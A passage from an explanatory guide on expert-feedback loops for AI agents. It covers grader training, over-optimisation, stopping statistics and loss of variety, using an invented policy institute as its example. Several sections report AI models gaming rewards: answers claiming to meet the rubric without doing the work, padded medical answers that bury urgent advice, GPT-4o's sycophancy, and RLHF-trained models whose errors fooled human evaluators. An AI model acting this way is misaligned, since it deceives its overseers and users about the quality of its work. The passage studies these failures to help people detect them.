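Ye and Benton also retrained the story writer from scratch with graders from different rounds. The graders from the second and third rounds could recover the full gap, but the one that had learned only from the untrained writer's stories couldn't. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later graders had also learned from the kinds of story the writer produces after training. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player needed continuing feedback for the same reason, and RL-XAR also learns new rubrics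 from the trained model's drafts.

Ye and Benton looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be useful before training against it. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score should be roughly proportional to:

average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

Suppose a grader gives four drafts advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and the expert scores them 50, 60, 55 and 65. The average product of advantage and expert score is (−70 + 91) / 4, or about 5, so training should help. If the expert had given the last draft 45, the average would be about −2 and training would probably do harm.

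Results were usually worse than the formula predicted. It often predicted a gain while the expert's score was falling, partly because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long. A related measure, the correlation between the expert's and the grader's advantages, was useful for choosing between similar graders, but measuring it well took about 1,000 expert judgements. Neither could replace asking the expert about new drafts.

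#### What would change with a human expert

Claude Opus 4.1 scored stories fairly consistently, with repeated scores for the same story typically varying by four or five points out of 100. Human experts can tire and change their criteria, so they would probably give a grader a less consistent standard to learn. Ye and Benton also tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

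Even the efficient versions take a lot of expert time. The story rubrics used about 3,000 expert judgements, which would take an editor 500 hours at ten minutes each. The fine-tuned grader that needed the fewest judgements used roughly 7,500. An AI company could pay for that, but a policy institute with three editors couldn't. The institute can still follow the general approach of collecting comments instead of bare scores, stopping when the experts' opinion of the results falls, and collecting new comments on new work.

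### Storing corrections without changing the weights

A small team can keep its experts' corrections in text files that the agent reads. In September 2026, Meta described a large version of this, built for staff who assess products for compliance. Its agent works from more than 200 files. Some record the organisation's positions, such as how it interprets a requirement. Others are "recipes", which set out the steps of an analysis but contain no facts about the subject. Each file lists the files it depends on and those that depend on it, so the effects of a change are easier to trace.

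When an expert corrects the agent, the system first works out what caused the mistake. Meta's engineers ask whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from the files it had. If so, they change the recipe; otherwise, they add the missing knowledge. If the experts disagree, the question goes back to people. The engineers initially classified corrections by their form. They assumed that a fact was missing if an expert supplied information, and blamed the recipe if the expert redirected the agent, but this often misidentified the cause.

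Suppose the invented institute's agent recommends a national school meals programme based on one small study, and an editor objects. If the guidance already has a rule about small studies, the agent needs a step that makes it check the size of each study before it writes a recommendation, rather than another rule. If there is no such rule, the institute should add one. If the other editors would have accepted the recommendation, the editors need to discuss their disagreement before the institute changes the guidance or the agent's steps.

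Several agents then draft the smallest edit that would solve the problem. Another agent, which sees only the proposed edit and not the reason for it, looks for contradictions, and an ordinary program checks for faults such as broken references. The system reruns the original case without telling the agent that it is a test, and a separate grader compares the result with the expert's correction. The system also runs older test cases to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. Finally, a human expert approves or rejects the edit. If the expert approves it, the corrected case joins the test set, and every later edit has to pass that case too.

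Meta reports that after six weeks, experts found the agent's work useful "almost all the time" and assessments took minutes instead of days. Meta doesn't say how many assessments or experts there were, or compare the agent with a simpler one that had the same documents. It also reports that no edit broke something that had previously worked. But the system keeps revising an edit until it passes the old tests, so this result is close to guaranteed for the cases in the test set and is weak evidence about any others.

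Like other written guidance, the files supply missing facts more easily than they change habits of style. That probably suits compliance, where many mistakes come from not knowing the organisation's position. An expert can also read an edit in less than a minute, and the team can undo it.

Because of criteria drift, a correction added to the test set in March may be wrong by September. If nobody removes outdated cases, the tests will block edits that the experts now want. Each case should therefore record which expert made the correction and when, so that somebody can review it.

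### How gains depend on the number of judgements

Nobody has measured how quickly agents improve with more human judgements across many kinds of expert work, but artificial tests by Fulcrum Research provide some evidence. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited number of chances to consult a judge with a hidden rubric.

The task was to write instructions for a small model that writes poems. Another model scored the poems against the hidden rubric, which rewarded features of a particular poet's style. The agent saw only the scores and had to work out what the judge liked. Each scored poem used up one judgement. When the agent had finished, its final instructions produced poems on new topics, and the researchers calculated:

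normalised score = (agent's score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric visible − score with no guidance)

A score of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as instructions written with access to the rubric. Across five rubrics and three runs of each, average scores rose with the number of judgements available. With smaller budgets, Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models, but it gained nothing from the largest budget, 10,000 judgements, and finished at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

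One run with a budget of 1,000 judgements shows how an agent can use scores efficiently. The hidden rubric was based on the poet John Milton. Claude Fable 5 first compared broad styles, from free verse to high Romantic. It then looked for features the best poems shared, combined the promising ones, and tried some opposite approaches to check that the scores fell. It tested 36 batches of 8 to 20 poems and used fewer than half of its judgements. The average score on new topics rose from 3.3 to 6.2, which closed 91% of the gap.

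More available judgements don't help if the agent doesn't use them. In Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited*, Claude Opus 4.6 could use 10,000 judgements but stopped after about 2,600 on average, with a normalised score of 0.47. Fulcrum then changed the software that ran the agent and added general prompts. The prompts it tested told the agent, among other things, that near-perfect scores were possible and that it should keep trying different ideas. After these changes, the agent used about 9,800 judgements and scored 0.85. It also gained more from each judgement, so the larger number explains only part of the improvement. A real team wouldn't know in advance that near-perfect work was possible.

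These judges applied one fixed rubric and could score thousands of poems without a break, which makes them much easier to learn from than a group of editors. An editor who spent ten minutes on each judgement would need over 400 hours to make even 2,600 of them. Most human feedback loops will stop long before they reach the number of judgements at which Girit and colleagues saw gains level off. If progress stalls after 60 judgements, the agent may be using them badly, or each one may contain too little information. An agent can learn much more from a score with two sentences of explanation than from a score alone.

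### Why later rounds yield less

The first round of corrections usually brings the largest gain, even when every round is well run. Suppose the institute's editors fail 15 of 30 drafts. Six bury the main finding, four make recommendations that the evidence doesn't support, and the other five each have a different fault. Adding one sentence to the instructions might fix the first six. Fixing the last five could take five separate corrections, each of which might help only one draft in thirty.

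Each round also yields fewer corrections as the agent improves. If half of 30 drafts fail, the editors write notes on 15, but if only a fifth fail, they still read all 30 and write notes on just six. The remaining faults may be rarer or subtler, which makes them harder to turn into a rule.

Some of the remaining failures may come from disagreements between editors rather than from the agent. If the editors would pass only 80% of good human briefings, an agent with a 67% pass rate has about 13 points left to gain, not 33. More corrections can't remove these disagreements, and they may make the agent's work worse if it switches back and forth between two people's preferences.

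The method of applying corrections can reach its limit too. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, the first rubric update produced nearly all of the gain from rubrics. After later updates, the grader soon gave nearly every story a high score, so its scores barely distinguished better stories from worse ones. Fine-tuned graders recovered far more of the gap, so the writer clearly hadn't reached its own limit. Results on the stalled benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* also improved sharply once a person gave the agent better instructions. A team whose progress has stopped should therefore try a different kind of correction before concluding that the agent can't do better. For example, editing a few drafts in full might help when general comments no longer do.

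### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the institute's editors pass 15 of 30 drafts in one round and 20 of 30 different drafts in the next. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 67%, and it would be natural to conclude that the corrections worked. The standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √[(0.50 × 0.50) / 30 + (0.67 × 0.33) / 30] ≈ 0.13

The rise is therefore 17 points with a standard error of about 13, and the 95% range runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 41. If the agent hadn't improved at all, luck would still produce a rise of five or more passes about one time in eight. Even if the agent had improved by 17 points, a test of this size would give a statistically significant result only about one time in four.

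To detect such an improvement reliably, the institute needs more drafts. The usual formula for the number in each round is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For pass rates of 50% and 67%, the formula gives about 135 drafts a round. Reading them at ten minutes each takes more than 22 hours. Detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many drafts.

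Using the same topics in both rounds makes the test more efficient, because some topics are harder than others. Suppose seven of the thirty topics go from fail to pass and two go from pass to fail. The pass rate still rises by 17 points, but the standard error falls to about 10 points, and the institute would need about 80 topics instead of 135. As with any held-out set, the editors' comments on those topics have to be kept out of the feedback loop.

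The editors could also compare the old and new drafts on each topic without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new draft on 21 of 30 topics, the result is unlikely to be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the new one would win on at least 21 topics only about 2% of the time. This is an easy way to check that the agent is improving, but it doesn't show whether the new drafts are good enough to publish, so the editors should also give each one a pass or fail.

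Measuring every round properly would leave the editors little time for anything else. A reasonable compromise is to collect corrections in rounds of 30 drafts, without relying much on the pass rates from those rounds, and to run a larger test after every three rounds. Before starting, the institute should also decide how much improvement would justify another three rounds.

Suppose the institute decides on 15 percentage points. In the first large test, the editors pass 90 of 135 drafts, or 67%. Three rounds later, they pass 94 of 135, or 70%. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 14. Even the upper end is below 15, so the institute can stop. If the upper end had been 20 points, the result would have been inconclusive, and the institute would have had to read more drafts or accept the uncertainty.

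The institute should act faster if the work seems to be getting worse. It loses little by going back to last week's instructions while it investigates. If it is training the model, it should save a copy before each round so that it can go back to an earlier version. A fall from 20 passes to 15 could be luck, just as the rise could, but the editors can compare drafts from the two versions before anyone trains the agent further.

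## How a loop drifts from the standard and how to notice

A team will usually notice if its agent's scores fall, but a decline in quality is much easier to miss while the scores are rising. The agent may have found a weakness in the grader or in the people who judge its work. Those people may have stopped judging for themselves, or they and the grader may have drifted from the standard together.

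### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when the grader's score keeps rising while the experts' opinion of the work falls. Suppose the invented policy institute's grader agrees with its editors except that it adds half a point for every statistic in a briefing. The first few statistics are relevant, so they improve the draft and both scores rise. By the tenth, each new statistic lowers the editors' score by 0.3 points but still raises the grader's by 0.2, so an agent trained against this grader will keep adding statistics.

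The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller graders on its judgments, and then optimised a language model against the smaller graders. The scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, while those from the smaller graders kept rising. Ye and Benton's repeated checks with the expert were meant to catch the same kind of fall.

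### Easy criteria that make up for a serious failure

A rubric can be over-optimised even if every criterion in it is sensible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer health questions. A grader checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met, as in one version of Gunjal and colleagues' method. The paper measured coverage as the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the ones used in training. It measured appropriateness as the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and never used in training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care.

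Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text. A language model did the scoring, so this isn't direct evidence of what clinicians would think. However, when two graders from different companies compared the answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model's, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

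The problem was that the reward added up the points from all the criteria. Reminding the patient to drink water can earn as many points as deciding correctly how urgent the case is, but it is much easier. A model can therefore get the decision wrong and make up the points on easier criteria.

The researchers saw this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This test is easy to run on any grader. The institute could delete the main recommendation from a good briefing and see whether the score falls.

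To fix this, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous conditions and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a model meets a group's three criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. It earns the group's points 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Raising the probability for the hardest criterion from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 7.2 percentage points, while raising the middle one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 4.5. With an equally weighted sum, both improvements would add the same amount to the expected score.

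The full version, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause. This names something that loses the whole group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers compared it with simpler changes:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
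| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score based on the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped. A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Asking the grader to read the whole checklist and give one score is much simpler than ProRubric and worked about as well in medicine, but in science only ProRubric recovered much of the loss.

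None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to where it started. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by doing well on another, and the model trained with it still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning the model to imitate a set of ready-made answers did better on both measures, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, but it lowered the model's scores on two tests with objective answers. The gains are a reason for a team that already has good exemplars to try them before building a reward.

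The effect also depended on the kind of work. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by about 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing, for unclear reasons. Research briefings are written work, but like medical answers, they can fail because of one bad recommendation. In medicine, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so experts should review new drafts early in the loop.

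### Claims in place of content

A model can also get credit by telling the grader that it has done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer science questions. A larger model saw each question's rubric and wrote answers meant to score as high as possible. A small model learned to imitate those answers, then trained on its own answers with a grader's rubric score as the reward.

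After 600 steps of this second stage, a keyword search flagged 75% of the model's answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness. In one case, when asked to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.65 out of 1.

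Wang and colleagues then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all the answers fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Most of the fall came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations by program lowered the average by only another 0.02. The grader could evidently recognise most of the empty answers but needed instructions to check for them.

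Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without it, the model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance but did neither itself, and the grader gave this full marks too.

Wang and colleagues tested a different first stage as a remedy. The small model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token. Training moved the small model's probabilities towards the larger model's, so the small model never learned to copy a complete answer written to score well with a grader. After the same second stage, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and strict regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

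This is good evidence that the first stage matters, but imitation doesn't always lead to such poor results. In the final comparison, which used strict grading throughout, the larger of two small models scored 0.82 after imitation and 0.83 after the alternative. Wang and colleagues used the strict grader only to diagnose the problem. Training a model against it might prevent empty claims, or it might teach the model to write passages that only look like evidence.

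A warning sign is that the grader starts giving different drafts the same score. With the imitation route, all eight answers to a question got full marks 41% of the time. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so when the scores are equal the model can't learn from the rubric, even if most of the answers are bad.

### Pleasing the people who rate the work

Replacing the grader with people removes some of these weaknesses and introduces others. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

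The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Users can rate advice as soon as they receive it, before they know whether it was good.

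OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new version did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically named sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the test results and user data rather than the testers' impressions.

The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward because a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The expert testers, by contrast, were judging against OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

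OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, it could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI announced them a week after the launch, before it could know whether they worked. It also published no figures showing how much the ratings had contributed to the problem.

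The invented institute could check for the same fault by requesting a briefing twice with the same sources. In one request, the minister's adviser mentions favouring a national school meals programme, and in the other, opposing it. If the recommendation changes with the adviser's opinion, the agent is fitting its advice to the reader's views.

### Wrong answers that people approve

People can often spot sycophancy if they look for it. A more worrying possibility is that training makes an agent's mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, has this effect. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote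 short programs.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with experience of programming had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the passages, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. The false approval rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

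| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose, but the trained model's errors were harder to spot. It backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they used all their time on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

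A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the passage results apply to ordinary training. They found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer properly. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passage, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right.

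Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the newer model or another change may have contributed to the difference.

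The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in deciding what was true. Chandna's team tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

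One result the critique doesn't overturn is that people approved more wrong answers from these trained models, but it is uncertain how often a well-designed loop would produce such a model. Wen and colleagues' results point to the same remedy as the critique, which is to give whoever supplies the reward enough information to recognise a wrong answer. When they trained a model on actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

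Until the institute gives its grader the sources, the grader has much the same problem as the faulty reward model, because it can judge only whether a recommendation sounds well supported. The editors should also take a few approved briefings each month and check every important claim against its source, without a time limit. If they find more errors than before training even though the pass rate has risen, the agent has become more convincing but not more accurate.

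### Raters who don't give their own judgement

A loop also depends on people doing the judging themselves. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who rate and criticise its models' answers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that several have lost their jobs for having AI do this work. One contractor admitted it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Another said people get caught "all the time". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it prohibits the practice and immediately removes from the project anyone it catches.

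A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, to sabotage the training.

These interviews show that careless ratings and sabotage both happen, but not how often. If they are rare, they are probably less dangerous than they sound. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If 5% of all ratings are random and another 5% come from saboteurs who are equally good at spotting the better answer but choose the other one, the share of ratings that favor the better answer falls only to about 76%. Cohen's kappa can also reveal these raters. Someone who chooses at random will have a kappa near 0 with careful colleagues, and a saboteur's will be negative.

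AI-written ratings are harder to detect because their errors aren't independent. Like the two grader models in Zhao, Chen and colleagues' study, raters who consult similar chatbots could agree very well with one another and with the grader while all overrating the same fluent prose, and the team would be paying experts to confirm the grader's opinion.

An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could then hide their use of AI more easily. Reviewers could mistake a careful writer's dashes for a sign of AI use, and Cox reports no figures on how many cases they catch or how many honest workers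 they wrongly accuse.

A small team has better options. The institute could ask an editor to talk through two or three verdicts each month, which is easy for anyone who has read the drafts. It could also include an occasional draft with a planted error that chatbots tend to miss. If the editors are short of time, it could ask them for fewer comments, since five comments from an editor are more useful than thirty from a chatbot.

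### Graders and raters moving together

A grader and the editors who rate drafts can drift from the standard together, so agreement between them doesn't show how close either is to it. Editors who read hundreds of the agent's drafts may get used to its faults, which is a harmful form of criteria drift. If the team keeps adjusting the grader to match the editors' latest verdicts, the grader will drift with them. The editors' scores can also shift toward the grader's if they see its score before giving their own.

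The reward and the human evaluators may also have shared a weakness from the start. For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing two very simple tests, because they had noticed that evaluators relied on tests like these. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A team that checked only agreement would have been satisfied with this reward, but training on it produced faulty programs that passed the simple tests and fooled the evaluators.

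One way to detect joint drift is to keep a fixed set of drafts from before the loop began and have people outside the loop judge them again. The drafts have to stay the same because a higher pass rate on new work could mean that the agent has improved. The judges have to come from outside because the editors' idea of good work may have changed without their noticing. The outside judges also shouldn't see earlier verdicts.

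Suppose the institute sets aside 40 old drafts in January. Its editors judge them, and so do three retired editors who never see the agent's later work. In June, everyone judges them again, with these invented results:

| Judge | Passed in January | Passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Current editors | 20 | 29 |
| Grader | 22 | 30 |
| Retired editors | 19 | 20 |

The current editors and the grader now agree on 39 of the 40 drafts, up from 34, even though the drafts haven't changed and the retired editors' opinion of them has hardly moved. On the usual check alone, the grader would appear to have improved. If the current editors changed ten verdicts from fail to pass and only one from pass to fail, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

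Without the retired editors' January verdicts, the gap in June could just mean that the two groups had always had different standards. Even with those verdicts, the test shows only that the current editors have changed, perhaps for a good reason, such as having learned that ministers prefer a rough answer today to a careful one next month. The head of the institute should ask the current editors to explain the ten changed verdicts before deciding which standard to keep.

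The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, criteria from clinicians outside the training exposed a decline that the usual score had hidden. A grader from the same family as the training grader also found a decline, but a smaller one. At OpenAI, testers noticed something that the ratings and user trials had missed. Neither case involved following a group of human raters for months to see whether their standards changed.

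A fixed set of old drafts can reveal a change in the judges, but not the agent's new tricks, because the old drafts don't contain them. Ye and Benton's graders needed fresh stories for the same reason. The retired editors should therefore also judge about ten recent drafts, undated and mixed in with the old ones.

### Signs, causes and checks

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the team should run the check before changing the loop.

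| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's scores rise, but experts aren't impressed | Over-optimisation | Have experts compare old and new drafts blind |
| Drafts get longer and the main point is harder to find | Easy criteria are making up for an important one | Delete the main point from a good draft and see whether its score falls |
| Nearly every draft gets full marks, or drafts praise themselves | The grader accepts claims in place of content | Regrade the drafts and require a quotation for each criterion |
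| Users' ratings rise while expert testers have doubts | The agent is pleasing its readers | Repeat a request with the opposite opinion in it |
| More drafts pass, but readers later find errors | The agent's mistakes have become more convincing | Check a sample of approved drafts against their sources, without a time limit |
| A rater works unusually fast, or several raters' comments sound alike | The raters are using AI or not reading | Ask them to talk through a few verdicts |
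| The grader and the experts agree more and pass more | They may be drifting together | Have outsiders judge the fixed set again, with some recent drafts |

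## What is lost when one standard is encoded

Even if the invented policy institute's loop never drifts and its agent writes exactly what the editors want, its briefings could all come to look alike. An editor who is usually in the minority could stop having any effect on them, and the grader could fail an excellent briefing because nobody at the institute writes that way.

These losses can occur separately. An agent might write in a dozen styles that all suit the same two editors, so its work is varied but the third editor's judgement has no influence. A grader that marks down unfamiliar work can do harm even if the agent never writes any, for example if the institute also uses the grader to screen submissions from outside authors.

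### How 60–40 becomes 98–2

Suppose the editors compare pairs of briefings that differ only in style. Style A ends with a recommendation, while style B sets out the options and leaves the choice to the reader. The editors prefer A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that learns this split exactly will score A above B by:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Under the usual objective for preference training, the best possible model multiplies the starting odds of A by an amount that depends on this gap and on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

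odds of A after training = starting odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the agent starts out writing A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The agent then writes A 98% of the time. If β is 1, it writes A 60% of the time, which matches the editors. Different starting points give different results:

| β | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 20% |
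|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With no penalty (β = 0), even a 51–49 preference would lead the model to give only the majority's answer. They use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the model completely ignores the minority's preference.

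A β of 0.1 isn't unusually low, since *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), describes 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. However, values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable, because the effect depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, and projects score work on different scales.

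The calculation assumes that there are only two styles, that nothing else affects the reward, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, which leaves more of the original variety. The calculation also assumes that the editors' split is the same for every request. If they prefer A for urgent questions and B for background briefings, a reward model that is given the request can learn the difference, and the agent can use each style where it fits. The damage occurs when different people prefer different styles for the same request, because the reward model has no information about who will read the briefing.

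Neutral editors wouldn't restore the variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their starting odds relative to each other, for any β. An agent that starts out writing A nine times out of ten would keep doing so even if the editors liked both styles equally.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Raters may also give familiar writing a higher score than it deserves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. They then used a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to measure how typical each answer was. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as:

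reward = true quality + α × log P₀(y | x)

P₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model would write answer y to request x, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When two answers are equally good, training to the optimum raises the base model's odds between them to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, that power is 6.7, so an opening that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes about 100 times as likely.

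The example is only a rough illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality. Clear writing is often easier to predict, so some of the preference for typical text may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduces variety, as preference training does. Zhang and colleagues also had one family of models continue poems at several stages of training, and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the outputs. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO. Fine-tuning on demonstrations therefore accounted for about 70% of the loss, although some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence. A team that fine-tunes on exemplars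 could end up with much more uniform work even if it never trains on preferences.

### How similar models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Switching between models may therefore add less variety than a team would expect.

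Those similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the original answers. Among pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Answers to one request share a topic and a format, which makes them look similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

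The reanalysis doesn't explain the whole effect. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of their paid participants' submissions were AI-written.

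In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also compared scores from reward models and grader models with average human ratings of 750 answers, with 25 ratings per answer. The scores matched the human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

Some of this drop is inevitable, because a grader has little real difference to detect when all the answers are about equally good, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when people disagree. Still, small grading errors matter in training. If a grader mistakenly scores one of two equally good styles 0.2 points higher and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is about seven times as likely to use that style as the other.

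### When people write with AI

Working with an agent can also make editors and authors more alike. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into six stages: planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or an AI agent handled each stage and passed the result on. The experiment involved 333 people and 427 stories, including drafts and revisions. Non-expert judges found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike.

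Li and colleagues then put people into one role in an otherwise all-AI process. Human planners made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the stories remained more varied after the AI wrote and revised them. Human revisers also increased variety but lowered the creativity ratings. People who wrote the draft or reviewed it made much less difference to variety.

This suggests that the institute's editors could preserve more variety by choosing a briefing's angle than by commenting on a finished draft. However, the experiment had only 21 to 24 complete sequences in each condition, and non-expert ratings of stories can't show whether an expert would accept the resulting briefings.

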